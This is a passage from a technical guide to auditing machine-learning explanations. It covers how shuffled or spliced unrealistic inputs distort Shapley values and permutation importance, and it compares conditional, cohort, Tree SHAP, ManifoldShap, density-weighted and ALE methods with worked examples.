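Ordinary-looking outputs can also be wrong. A random forest for house prices predicts an average of prices in its training data, so it can't return a price outside their range, however strange the input. A classifier's probabilities also lie between 0 and 1 for any input. For these models, the auditor should look at the individual rows where the output changed most and check whether the change makes sense.

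### Refit the model and measure the disagreement

Equally accurate models can disagree where there was no training data. The auditor trains the model several times, with different random starting points or samples of the data, and keeps the versions with similar accuracy. The auditor then measures how much more their predictions differ on invented rows than on real ones.

If the outcome in the correlation example is the average of x₁ and x₂, the models f = x₁ and g = x₂ are equally accurate, each with a typical error of 0.16. Their predictions differ by the gap between x₁ and x₂, which is typically 0.32 on real rows and 1.41 on shuffled rows, about four and a half times as large.

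Hooker and Mentch studied this using two features, x₁ and x₂, with a correlation of 0.9. The outcome was x₁ plus a little noise, so x₂ had no effect. They trained 100 neural networks and 100 random forests on samples of 200 points. The neural networks' predictions varied much more from one network to another in the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, than near the data.

The forests had a different problem. Each tree predicts the average outcome of the training rows that fall in the same region as the input. For an input with low x₁ and high x₂, some trees use rows where both features are low and others use rows where both are high. The forest's prediction in that corner therefore changes with x₂, although the true outcome doesn't. This error comes from the way trees work, so refitted forests may all make it and agree with one another. The auditor should include other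 kinds of model among the refits.

It is better to compare predictions than explanations, because explanations can differ between good models for reasons other than unrealistic data points. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) trained five kinds of model on 10,000 simulated credit scores, and all had low error. The true SHAP importance of the number of credit inquiries was 37.5, but the models' values ranged from 35.6 to 41.8, and two models reversed the order of the two least important features. The four features were independent, so splicing rows together could not have caused these differences by creating unrealistic combinations.

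### Recompute the explanation with realistic rows

The last check repeats the calculation with a reference distribution that preserves the dependencies among the features. In the Boston regression, Borgonovo and colleagues found that shuffling the large-lot feature increased the squared error by about 220. Predicting the average price for every house gives a squared error of only about 84. When they restricted the new values to ones that fit the other features, the large-lot feature's importance fell to 0.72 and the crime rate's fell from 95 to 0.65. Tax and access to highways became the most important features.

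The recomputed figure is also uncertain. A second way of generating realistic values gave the large-lot feature an importance of 54, 75 times the first figure.

A large drop doesn't have to come from bad extrapolation. Formulas from Hooker and Mentch for linear regression make this clear. For standard normal features and a weight β, the importance per row is approximately

unrestricted shuffling: 2β²

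realistic values only: 2β² × (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the feature and the one other feature in the model. At a correlation of 0.95, the importance falls by about 90 per cent even if the regression is exactly right everywhere, because the restricted version measures only what the feature adds beyond the other.

The refits can help separate the two causes, because extrapolation is a less likely reason for the drop if different kinds of model agree on the invented rows. The auditor should also keep both versions of the explanation. In the bank example from Mase and colleagues, the realistic version gives zero for every feature, so on its own it would hide the model's rule about the impossible customer.

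### Correlation and permutation importance

To show that permutation importance can be wrong, researchers need data for which they know the right answer. Hooker and Mentch, who later revised their work with Zhou, simulated an outcome from ten features:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

Each feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The features are independent except for x₁ and x₂, whose correlation is either 0 or 0.9. In each of 50 simulations with 2,000 rows, the researchers fitted a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network with 20 hidden units, and ranked the features by permutation importance.

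Without correlation, all three models ranked the features correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same weight. Both models often ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₉ too, although x₉ has a larger weight. The linear regression still ranked the features correctly.

Hooker and Mentch then lowered the weights of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8 and varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, any correlation made the two features look more important than x₃, x₄ and x₅. More data removed the effect when the correlation was weak and reduced it when the correlation was strong.

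The models differ because they extrapolate differently. A linear regression applies the same weight everywhere, so its importance scores don't depend on the correlation. A neural network's predictions fluctuate in the corners where there is no data. These fluctuations add to the importance score instead of cancelling out, because the score uses squared errors.

An irrelevant feature can gain importance in a forest because some trees use rows from the wrong end of the data. This doesn't fully explain why two features with equal effects should both gain importance. Hooker and Mentch suggest that x₁ and x₂ form a stronger joint signal when they rise and fall together, so the trees split on them more often. The forest then follows their effect more closely near the ends of their range, where forests usually flatten it.

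An auditor has to check the particular model in use, because the type of model alone doesn't predict the size of the problem. When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the simulation, only the forest gave x₁ and x₂ inflated importance. Its average squared error on new data was 0.12, while the neural network's was about 0.01, no more than the noise.

The two teams also define the right answer differently. Hooker and Mentch use the weights in the formula, while Borgonovo and colleagues use what x₁ adds to the other features. At a correlation of 0.9, x₁ ranks below x₇ under the second definition, even though x₇ has half its weight, and the regression's shuffled score for x₁ is five times too high. Whether shuffling works for the regression therefore depends on the definition, but the forest's score for x₁ is too high under both.

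The alternatives Hooker and Mentch recommend don't recover the weights either. The two researchers tried removing a feature and retraining, shuffling it and retraining, and drawing realistic values for it. These methods gave consistent rankings across the three kinds of model, but they ranked x₁ and x₂ too low relative to the weights, because each feature can substitute for the other. Hooker and Mentch therefore suggest removing correlated features together and retraining the model.

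They found a similar disagreement in real data on hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high on a random forest's standard permutation score, but it ranked low when they shuffled it and trained a new forest. Nobody knows its true importance here. A new forest can probably recover much of the information in temperature from features such as the season, so the low rank doesn't mean that temperature has no effect on rentals.

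### Outliers created by splicing

Frye and colleagues tested marginal and conditional Shapley values on an outlier detector. They simulated 10,000 rows with 20 features each, and 99 per cent of the rows were ordinary. In an ordinary row, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five features were readings of the opposite value.

The detector was an isolation forest, which flags rows that a few random splits can separate from the rest. It classified every row correctly at each of eight noise levels. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong if the first five features did not receive the five largest Shapley values. Marginal explanations were wrong in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

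Suppose a simplified detector returns 1 for any row that mixes 0s and 1s, and 0 for any other row. The outlier to explain has five 1s followed by fifteen 0s. When only the sixth feature is known, the marginal method keeps that feature's 0 and fills in the rest from a random row. About half the time, the random row is all 1s, so the spliced row is a mixture and the detector returns 1. The sixth feature then gets credit for an outlier that the splicing created. The conditional method fills in 0s, so the detector returns 0.

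In the marginal calculation, the first feature revealed adds 1/2, and the first feature revealed from the other group adds the remaining 1/2. In the conditional calculation, the output stays at 0 until the known values include both a 0 and a 1, then rises to 1. The averages over all orders are as follows.

| Version | Each of the first five features | Each of the other fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.100 | 0.033 |
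| Conditional | 0.150 | 0.017 |

Both versions rank the right features first, but the ratio is three to one for marginal values and nine to one for conditional ones. A real isolation forest gives a graded score that varies with the noise, which would probably change the ranking more easily at three to one. In one example from Frye and colleagues, the seventh feature received more credit than three of the first five.

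Comparing the outputs would have revealed the problem. When none of the first five features was known, the detector's outputs on realistic rows matched those for ordinary data, but its outputs on spliced rows had a very different distribution and included false outliers.

Frye and colleagues take the true explanation to be that the first five features break a pattern found in the rest of the data. This definition favours conditional values, which use that pattern. Giving the other fifteen features some credit, as marginal values do, would fairly describe the detector's formula, which responds to a clash among any of the 20 features. But someone investigating a flagged case usually wants to know what is unusual about it, and here the marginal values often point to the wrong features. The conditional values also had an advantage they would lack in practice, because Frye and colleagues could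 sample from the exact distribution that generated the data.

### Negative importance from an accurate model

Shapley values can also measure a feature's importance across a whole data set. Frye and colleagues average each feature's Shapley value for the probability that the model gives to the true label. These averages add up to the model's accuracy above a baseline, so each one is meant to be the feature's share of that accuracy. A negative share suggests that the feature makes the model worse.

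They produced a negative share with two yes-or-no features, which can be read as whether a patient's disease is severe and whether the treatment is intensive. The label is whether the patient dies. The following numbers illustrate the same pattern.

| Disease | Treatment | Share of patients | Chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Light | 45% | 0.2 |
| Mild | Intensive | 5% | 0.1 |
| Severe | Light | 5% | 0.9 |
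| Severe | Intensive | 45% | 0.8 |

Suppose the model predicts exactly these chances. The marginal Shapley value of intensive treatment for the predicted risk of death is always −0.05, because the treatment lowers the risk by 0.1 however ill the patient is. But most patients who receive it are severely ill, and most of those die. The treatment feature therefore usually moves the prediction away from the actual outcome, and its share of the accuracy is −0.023.

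The conditional calculation takes into account that intensive treatment is a sign of severe disease. For a severely ill patient with intensive treatment, the treatment feature raises the predicted risk by 0.11, and its share of the accuracy is +0.054. Including treatment doesn't harm the model, since the average probability that the best possible model gives to the true label would fall from 0.694 to 0.692 if it used severity alone.

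Every combination in the table occurs, and the model is right about all of them, so neither impossible rows nor bad extrapolation can explain the negative share. The marginal value correctly describes the effect of treatment in the model's formula, but the average is misleading when read as a share of accuracy, which is the standard that Frye and colleagues apply. As with the linear regression, which method is better depends on how the right answer is defined.

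Their result on real data is harder to interpret. They trained a neural network to predict whether an abalone was older or younger than the median age, with an accuracy of 78 per cent. One physical measurement had a large negative marginal share, while the conditional shares stayed positive. Many spliced animals are far from any real one, so the network's extrapolation may have added to the effect seen in the treatment example. Refitting the network and comparing the predictions on spliced abalone would help show how much it added.

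## Computing explanations from realistic data points

An auditor who wants an explanation based on realistic rows will rarely find enough rows in the data set that match the known values exactly. Researchers have therefore tried estimating the missing values, comparing each case only with real ones, discarding unrealistic inputs, and moving a feature in small steps. Each method depends on an assumption about the data or a choice by the analyst, and either can mislead.

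### Drawing missing values from an assumed distribution

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) drew the unknown features from an estimate of their distribution given the known ones. According to Chen and colleagues, the estimate was a Gaussian distribution, a Gaussian copula or an empirical distribution.

The Gaussian method assumes that the features jointly follow a normal distribution, so the analyst only needs their averages and covariances. With μ for the averages, Σ for the covariance matrix, S for the known features and R for the rest, the average of the unknown features is

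E( X_R | X_S = x_S ) = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ ( x_S − μ_S )

If two standard normal features, x₁ and x₂, have a correlation of 0.95 and x₁ is known to be 2, the method draws x₂ from a normal distribution with mean 1.9 and standard deviation 0.31. The marginal method draws x₂ from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Real features are often not normally distributed, so a Gaussian draw can give a defendant −0.4 prior arrests. The copula method avoids this by converting each feature's values to normal scores with the same ranks, making the Gaussian draw on those scores, and converting the result back to the feature's original scale. Every drawn value then lies within that feature's observed range.

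Both methods can miss a curved relationship. Suppose x₁ is standard normal and x₂ = x₁². The two features have a correlation of zero, and so do their normal scores. When x₁ is 0, x₂ must also be 0, but both methods draw x₂ from its whole distribution, as the marginal method does.

The empirical method, as Mase and colleagues describe it, measures how far each row lies from the case on the known features, allowing for their correlations, and gives closer rows more weight. It combines the case's known values with nearby rows' values for the other features, so it still creates combinations that nobody observed. The analyst must also choose a distance scale for each set of known features. If the scale is too wide, every row counts about equally and the result approaches the marginal one, while a scale that is too narrow makes the result depend on one or two rows.

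Chen and colleagues used the Gaussian method to study how correlation moves credit between features. Their model is f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, the features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the case is (1,1,1). With independent features, the Shapley values are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ, the formula gives

φ₂ = 2 + ρ/2

φ₃ = 3 − ρ/2

As ρ approaches 1, both values approach 2.5, although the model's weights do not change. Chen and colleagues also found that estimates based on a random sample of feature sets took longer to converge when correlations were higher.

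Conditional values also depend on which features are listed. In the health survey example, the conditional explanation was close to the marginal one until Chen and colleagues added body mass index, which the model doesn't use, to the list. In the example by Janzing and colleagues with two identical features, x₁ gets 1/2 if it is the only feature listed, but 1/4 if x₂ is listed too. An auditor should therefore settle the list before computing conditional values, because a developer could make a sensitive feature look less important by adding others that are correlated with it.

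### Learning the missing values

Frye and colleagues propose two estimators that learn the dependencies from the data instead of assuming their form. Their generative estimator uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress each row into a few hidden numbers and then rebuild it. The best version for the abalone data used two hidden numbers. The method works as follows:

1. An encoder learns to turn a complete row into a distribution over the hidden numbers, and a decoder learns to turn hidden numbers back into a row.
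2. A second encoder receives only some of the features and learns to produce a similar distribution.
3. To explain a case, the analyst gives its known features to the second encoder, draws hidden numbers, decodes them into complete rows and averages the model's output over those rows.

The supervised estimator skips the invented rows. A new neural network g receives the case with some features masked by a special value, −1, and learns to predict the original model's output for the whole case. Training minimises

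average of ( f(x) − g(x_S) )²

over cases and over sets of known features. The best prediction under squared error is an average, so a perfectly trained g would return the conditional value function.

The same squared error can measure how well any estimator works, and it needs only real rows. Frye and colleagues report these errors on held-out data:

| Data set | Marginal splicing | Generative | Supervised |
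|---|---|---|---|
| Drug survey | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The error can't reach zero, because a few features alone don't determine the model's output. For the drug survey, the lowest possible error is 0.0436. The generative estimator therefore removed about half of the avoidable error in marginal splicing. The supervised estimator removed nearly all of it, as expected, since it trains directly on this measure. It also needed about a tenth as many runs of the model for the same precision. But the analyst must retrain it for every model, whereas one generative estimator can serve all the models that use the same data.

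Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) criticise both estimators in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*. The generative one rebuilds the whole row, so the known features may no longer have the values they had in the case.

Yeh and colleagues object to the supervised estimator because a sufficiently flexible network would memorise the training rows. Suppose an applicant has a predicted risk of 0.9, the average is 0.5, and nobody else shares any of her four feature values. A network that has memorised her row returns 0.9 when given any one of those values, so the first feature revealed gets all the credit for the 0.4 difference. Each feature comes first equally often, so each gets 0.1, however the model being explained uses it. Yeh and colleagues prove that a network with the lowest possible training error gives this result.

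Frye and colleagues chose their network's settings on held-out rows, which guards against memorisation, and the drug survey result suggests that this worked. But the ten features in that survey take only two values each. With continuous features, nobody knows the lowest possible error, so equal credit across all features in a case is a warning sign.

A dishonest developer could also tamper with the supervised network. Yeh and colleagues retrained such a network for a biased income model so that sex received less than half its original importance. The network's error on validation data went from 0.0278 to 0.0277, so checking the error would not have revealed the change. An auditor should train this network independently.

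### Comparing a case only with real ones

Cohort Shapley uses no invented rows. For each feature, the analyst decides which values count as similar to the case's value. When some features are known, the value function is the average prediction for the real rows that are similar to the case on those features. Mase and colleagues call this group of rows a cohort, and each feature revealed narrows it. A feature is important if revealing it changes the cohort's average prediction a lot.

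The bank's customer file from the earlier example has seven possible rows, which are all the combinations except (1,1,0). The model is f = x₁ − 2x₂, so a savings account adds one point and a current account subtracts two. The case to explain is a customer with neither account and fewer than two products, (0,0,0). All the features are binary, so "similar" means equal.

| Known features | Outputs for the matching rows | Average |
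|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, −2, −2, 1, 1, −1 | −3/7 |
| x₁ | 0, 0, −2, −2 | −1 |
| x₂ | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1/2 |
| x₃ | 0, −2, 1 | −1/3 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0, 0 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0, −2 | −1 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| all three | 0 | 0 |

Each feature comes first in two of the six orders, last in two, and second in two. Averaging its contributions gives

φ₁ = ( 2(−4/7) − 1/2 − 2/3 + 2(−1/2) ) / 6 = −139/252 ≈ −0.552

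φ₂ = ( 2(13/14) + 1 + 5/6 + 2(1) ) / 6 = 239/252 ≈ 0.948

φ₃ = ( 2(2/21) + 0 + 0 + 0 ) / 6 = 2/63 ≈ 0.032

The values add up to 3/7, the amount by which this customer's score exceeds the average. As before, the unused x₃ gets a little credit. The marginal values are −3/7, 6/7 and 0. The cohort values for x₁ and x₂ are further from zero because the missing row makes having both accounts less common. A customer with no savings account is therefore slightly more likely than average to have a current account, which lowers the expected score further.

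Similarity is hard to define for continuous features. An analyst can require values to lie within a fixed distance of each other or sort them into bands. Mase and colleagues cite statistical work in which the benefit of extra bands shrinks after about five or ten. Wide bands group unlike people together, while narrow bands soon leave only the case itself in the cohort, which leads to the equal credit described above. An auditor can check the choice by listing the people in each cohort and asking whether they are fair comparisons. The Shapley values add up to the gap between the average for the smallest cohort and the overall average, so they may not exactly account for the person's own prediction.

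The method requires only the predictions, so an auditor can use it without access to the model. Mase and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. They had scores and two-year arrest records for 5,278 Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida. They studied the prediction error, which is the actual outcome minus the predicted one, with rearrest coded as 1 and no rearrest as 0. Learning that a defendant was Black lowered the average error by 3.6 percentage points, and learning that a defendant was White raised it by 5.4. By this measure, Black defendants reoffended less often than predicted and White defendants more often.

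Race was not an input to COMPAS, so a method that ignores unused features could not have produced these figures, but the figures do not show how the difference arises. Mase and colleagues cite other researchers who found no dependence on race except through age and criminal history. They also accept that the data are probably inadequate for judging the tool's merits.

Exact calculation takes time that grows exponentially with the number of features, though the analyst can sample the orders instead.

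### What Tree SHAP computes

Tree SHAP is a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. Mase and colleagues compare eight methods and list only Tree SHAP and cohort Shapley as using observed data alone. Frye and colleagues found that Tree SHAP's values for the drug survey roughly followed the marginal values, and they conclude that it does not compute conditional values. The two statements are compatible because a method can use only observed data without computing conditional values.

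The algorithm sends the case down each tree. It follows the matching branch when a split uses a known feature, and both branches when the feature is unknown, weighting each by the share of training rows that went that way. It then averages the outputs at the ends of the branches using those weights. The outputs come from real training rows, and the algorithm never builds a spliced row. But the weights reflect only the splits higher up the same path, so they capture only part of the dependence among the features. A feature that the tree never splits on gets no credit, however informative it is.

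An analyst could write the bank's model, f = x₁ − 2x₂, as a tree that splits on x₁ first or as one that splits on x₂ first. Both trees give the same output for every possible input, but for the customer (0,0,0), the Tree SHAP values are −0.500, 0.929 and 0 with the first tree and −0.464, 0.893 and 0 with the second. For x₁ and x₂, both sets of values lie between the marginal and conditional values, and where they lie depends on the order of the splits.

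Frye and colleagues explain their result similarly. Trees tend to split on the most predictive features first, and in the drug survey Tree SHAP gave more credit than the marginal method to the most predictive feature and somewhat less to the others. Mase and colleagues also object that the trees' definition of similarity depends partly on the outcome they were fitted to and differs from tree to tree. A defendant who asked whom the tool had compared him with would get no clear answer.

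An auditor should treat Tree SHAP as closer to the marginal method and shouldn't rely on it to find proxies. Frye and colleagues ran it with the SHAP package's "tree path dependent" setting. Results may differ under another setting, so the audit report should record the setting and the package version.

### Discarding inputs outside the manifold

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that conditional values depend too much on the data distribution. A change in the correlation between two features can change the explanation even when the model stays the same, and a feature the model doesn't use can get almost as much credit as one it does. They tested this with a model whose output was x₁ and whose unused second feature, x₂, had a correlation of 0.85 with x₁. In more than 30 per cent of 500 cases, the conditional method ranked x₂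 as more important.

Their alternative, ManifoldShap, draws the unknown features as the marginal or causal method would and discards any input outside a chosen region Z. The value function is

v(S) = E( f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z )

In practice, the analyst trains a classifier to recognise inputs in Z and averages the model's output over the draws that the classifier accepts. This takes little more computation than the marginal calculation. In the test with x₁ and x₂, ManifoldShap ranked the wrong feature first in 4 per cent of cases. Taufiq and colleagues then changed the model outside the region that holds 99.9 per cent of the data, so that it also responded to x₂ there. Causal values, which had always ranked x₁ first, now ranked x₂ first in more than half of the cases. ManifoldShap did so in about 10 per cent, the lowest share among the methods they tried.

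ManifoldShap is still partly open to the objection it was meant to answer, as the bank example shows. Let Z contain the seven possible customers. When x₃ = 0 is the only known value, the method combines it with x₁ and x₂ from each of the seven rows and discards (1,1,0), which is outside Z. The remaining six inputs have an average output of −1/3, the same as in the cohort calculation, so x₃ again gets 2/63.

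| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −0.429 | 0.857 | 0 |
| Tree SHAP, x₂ split first | −0.464 | 0.893 | 0 |
| Tree SHAP, x₁ split first | −0.500 | 0.929 | 0 |
| ManifoldShap | −0.444 | 0.841 | 0.032 |
| Cohort Shapley | −0.552 | 0.948 | 0.032 |

Taufiq and colleagues prove that an unused feature gets zero credit under the marginal version of their method if the limits of Z for each feature do not depend on the values of the other features. Few realistic regions have that shape, because features tend to depend on each other, which is also why splicing is a problem. Taufiq and colleagues defend giving credit to an unused feature by arguing that a model that does use it could give identical outputs throughout Z. Frye and colleagues defend conditional values with much the same argument.

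ManifoldShap gets closer to the conditional method as the manifold gets thinner. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, ManifoldShap keeps only the inputs where they match and gives exactly the conditional values. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that their method loses causal accuracy when the manifold is sparse or has few dimensions. It therefore helps least with the problem of unused features when data are tightly correlated, as the abalone measurements are.

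Another weakness of computing explanations from realistic data points is that the analyst has to decide where the manifold ends, which a sample cannot settle. The analyst can keep every input whose probability density exceeds a threshold, or the smallest region that holds, say, 99 per cent of the data. Raising the density threshold removes more unrealistic inputs but also discards more real but unusual people.

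Taufiq and colleagues tested ManifoldShap on models built for the COMPAS data and for US crime data. The models used only race on realistic inputs and only irrelevant columns elsewhere. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked an irrelevant column first. The causal, conditional and density-weighted methods ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race. However, the models switched columns at the boundary of region Z, the same region that ManifoldShap used. A real auditor would not know where a developer had put the boundary, so they should repeat the calculation with several thresholds to see whether the ranking changes.

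### Weighting outputs by density

A softer approach keeps every input but gives unlikely ones less weight. Yeh and colleagues multiply the model's output by the probability density p at each input. With x′ for a fixed reference case, their value function is

v(S) = f( x_S, x′_R ) × p( x_S, x′_R )

An absurd output at a nearly impossible input then contributes almost nothing. Yeh and colleagues prove that only this value function satisfies a set of conditions they propose, one of which limits the effect of changes to the model where data are rare.

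To estimate the density, they train a classifier to separate real rows from artificial noise. If the noise has density q and the classifier gives an input a probability c of being real, then

p = q × c / (1 − c)

This is faster than learning a conditional distribution. On a set of photographs, training the classifier took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for Frye's supervised network. The Shapley calculation took about 1,800 seconds per image with either method, so the shorter training time matters less if the auditor has many images to explain.

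Yeh and colleagues also trained an income model to depend on sex, then altered it so that the dependence reversed on unrealistic inputs. The two versions made the same prediction for over 99 per cent of test cases. The density-weighted value for sex fell only slightly, while the values from the conditional methods fell by more than half.

Taufiq and colleagues raise a serious objection, which is that the method explains f × p instead of f. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal features and the model is f = exp(x₁²/2). Multiplying by the density gives

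f × p = exp(x₁²/2) × exp(−x₁²/2 − x₂²/2) / 2π = exp(−x₂²/2) / 2π

The product depends only on x₂, so the method gives x₁ no credit, even though x₁ is the only feature the model uses. The features are uncorrelated and none of the data points are impossible, so the weighting causes the error.

The Shapley values also no longer add up to a difference between predictions. Two applicants with the same predicted risk can get values of very different sizes because one has a more common profile. The method may still help detect tampering, as in the income test, but a lender shouldn't use it to tell an applicant why her risk is high.

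### Moving a feature in small steps

Accumulated local effects (ALE), a method by Apley and Zhu (2020), takes a different route. It draws a curve of how the average prediction changes with one feature, using only small changes to real rows. Borgonovo and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals.
2. For each interval, take the real rows whose value falls inside it. Run the model on each row twice, with the feature set to the upper end of the interval and then to the lower end, and average the differences.
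3. Add up these averages from the lowest interval to obtain the curve.

For a person with an income of £31,000, accumulated local effects (ALE) might compare the model's predictions at £30,000 and £35,000, but never at £200,000. Keeping the changes small avoids most extrapolation. If the model does not use a feature, the two predictions are always the same, so the feature's ALE curve is flat.

An example is the model f = x₁·x₂, where both features run from 0 to 1 and are almost equal in every row. Near x₁ = t, x₂ is also about t, so a small step in x₁ changes the output by t times the step. ALE adds up these changes to give the curve t²/2. The marginal approach averages over all values of x₂ and gives the straight line t/2. At t = 0.5, the ALE curve has risen by 0.125 and the marginal line by 0.25. The marginal line rises more because it includes rows with low x₁ and high x₂, which do not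 occur.

The curve averages over different people at each point, so it doesn't predict what would happen to one person whose income rose from the bottom of the range to the top. The result also depends on the width of the intervals, because wide ones bring back unrealistic inputs and narrow ones may hold too few rows for a stable average. If one feature is an exact function of others, changing it even slightly while holding the others fixed produces an impossible row.

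### Restricted shuffling and the 2026 importance measures

Borgonovo and colleagues adapt these ideas to measure a feature's importance across a whole data set. Their main proposal replaces ordinary shuffling with a restricted version. It builds on work by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), who predicted a feature from the others and shuffled only the residuals, the parts that the prediction misses. Some of the resulting points still fell outside the range of the data. Borgonovo and colleagues reduce this problem by first converting each feature to normal scores, as the copula method does:

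1. Convert every feature to normal scores.
2. Predict the score of feature j from the scores of the other features, and record each row's residual.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the rows and add them to the predictions.
4. Convert the new scores back to the original scale, run the model and record the loss of accuracy.

Suppose the other features predict a score of 1.9 for a row. Adding a residual of 0.2 from another row gives a new score of 2.1, which corresponds to about the 98th percentile of feature j. The new value is therefore high, like the one it replaces.

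Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows have the same distribution as the old ones if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence among the features. Otherwise the residuals may not be interchangeable. For example, if savings still vary more among older people than younger ones after the conversion, a 20-year-old could receive a residual that only makes sense for a 60-year-old.

A second version uses knockoffs, artificial copies of the features designed to have the same joint distribution as the originals. The analyst generates them from the normal scores and converts them back to the original scale. The guarantee again requires the features to have a Gaussian copula.

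Borgonovo and colleagues tested both versions on Hooker and Mentch's simulated data, with a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂. For the linear regression and the neural network, their results nearly matched the values they count as true. The random forest's results varied more. The test is favourable because the simulation links the two features through a Gaussian copula.

The Boston housing data give less reason for confidence. The residual and knockoff methods, which gave such different scores for the regression's large-lot feature, also disagreed for the neural network. For the highway-access feature, ordinary shuffling gave a score about 300 per cent higher than the residual method's and about 200 per cent higher than the knockoff method's, so the knockoff score was about a third higher than the residual one. Both methods suggest that ordinary shuffling inflated the score, but they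 disagree on how much.

Borgonovo and colleagues also derive two importance indices from ALE. The first averages the squared change in prediction across each interval, and the second averages the squared slope. On the simulated data, the first index was far from the true values and ranked the features wrongly. The second gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅, as though no features were correlated.

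A linear model with weight β shows why. For a feature that runs from 0 to 1 in K equal intervals, each step changes the prediction by β/K, so

first index = β² / (2K²)

second index = β² × (variance of the feature) / (variance of the outcome)

With a weight of 1, the first index is 0.005 with ten intervals and about 0.001 with 20, for the same model and data. The second index doesn't depend on the number of intervals here, but it has no term for the correlation between features. It is a reasonable measure of how strongly the model's formula responds to a feature where data exist, but not of what the feature adds beyond the others. Borgonovo and colleagues themselves warn that the ALE indices are sensitive to the choice of intervals and that extrapolation still affects the first index.

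### Choosing a method

No estimator is best for every data set, so an auditor should run at least two that rest on different assumptions. For conditional values, the auditor can compare them directly using Frye's squared error on held-out rows. If two estimators have similar errors but rank the features differently, the report should give both rankings. If the auditor has only a file of predictions, cohort Shapley is the practical choice.

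| Method | What the analyst needs | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian or copula sampling | Model, averages and correlations | Many draws for each set of known features | Misses curved dependence; a plain Gaussian can draw impossible values |
| Neighbour weighting | Model, data, a scale for closeness | A scale for each set of known features | Drifts towards marginal values where data are sparse |
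| Generative estimator | Model, enough data to train an autoencoder | Training once per data set, then many model runs | Known values may change when the network rebuilds a row |
| Supervised estimator | Model, enough data to train a second network | Training again for every model | Memorised rows give every feature equal credit |
| Cohort Shapley | Predictions and features only | Grows exponentially unless the analyst samples orders | Depends on the definition of "similar"; small cohorts |
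| Tree SHAP, path-dependent | A tree model and its training counts | Low | Depends on the order of splits; cannot detect unused proxies |
| ManifoldShap | Model, data, a boundary for the manifold | Marginal calculation plus a classifier | A wrong boundary; close to conditional values on thin manifolds |
| Density weighting | Model, data, an estimate of density | A classifier, then one model run per value | Explains the output multiplied by density |
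| ALE curve | Model, data, a set of intervals | Two model runs per row for each feature | Depends on the intervals; does not explain single cases |
| Residual shuffling or knockoffs on normal scores | Model, data, outcomes | Residual version: one regression per feature | Unreliable if a Gaussian copula fits badly |

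## Using unrealistic data points on purpose in an audit

An explanation built only from realistic rows can't distinguish two models that agree on those rows. Suppose a lender records both the income an applicant declares and the income her bank deposits imply, and for past applicants the two figures nearly always match. Model A uses only the declared income and model B uses only the deposits, so their past decisions are the same. If an auditor enters a declared income of £60,000 with deposits of £20,000, A approves the loan and B refuses it. This difference matters if applicants might start overstating their incomes, and the auditor can find it only by using an input unlike the past data.

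### Checking whether the model uses a feature

To find out whether a model uses a feature, the auditor changes that feature, holds the others fixed and checks whether the output changes. A single change in the output shows that the model uses the feature, even if the row is impossible, because a model that ignores a feature returns the same output whatever the feature's value. In the bank's customer file, the model x₁·x₂·(1 − x₃) returns 0 for every possible customer, so no comparison of real rows can show that it uses x₃. But it returns 0 for (1,1,1) and 1 for the impossible row (1,1,0), which shows that it does.

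The auditor learns less if the output stays the same. Changing x₃ never affects this model's output for customers who lack one of the two accounts, so the auditor should repeat the test with other values of the fixed features.

Mase and colleagues exclude impossible data when they explain decisions, but accept that such data may help in judging whether a feature contributes to accuracy. They describe shuffling a feature's values as a "one way diagnostic". If shuffling barely reduces accuracy, the feature probably plays a minor role in the predictions. A large drop in accuracy is less informative, because the model may be extrapolating badly.

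Accuracy alone can mislead an auditor who is looking for discrimination. Suppose shuffling the sex column turns 50 correct decisions into errors and 50 errors into correct decisions. The accuracy stays the same, although 100 people received a different decision. The auditor should therefore compare the model's outputs before and after shuffling, as well as its accuracy.

### Rare and future cases

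Mase and colleagues also see possible uses for combinations that could occur but that nobody has recorded. A lender that plans to accept recent immigrants, for example, may have few past applicants with a high income and no local credit history. The auditor can take real applications, set the length of credit history to zero and see how the model's output changes.

Nobody knows whether these invented applicants would have repaid, so the auditor can't measure the model's accuracy on them. The auditor can still check that adding a missed payment doesn't improve the score and that several equally accurate versions of the model give similar answers. If the answers differ widely, the training data don't determine the right one, and the lender would do better to send such applications to a member of staff.

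Marginal Shapley values are a poor substitute for this test because they average over plausible and absurd combinations alike. If the score drops by 100 points in one of 200 invented rows and stays the same in the rest, the average change is only half a point. The auditor should choose the cases deliberately and report each result separately. No future applicant will have graduated before she was born, so a logically impossible case like this belongs in the test only if a data-entry error could produce it.

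### Faulty records that reach real systems

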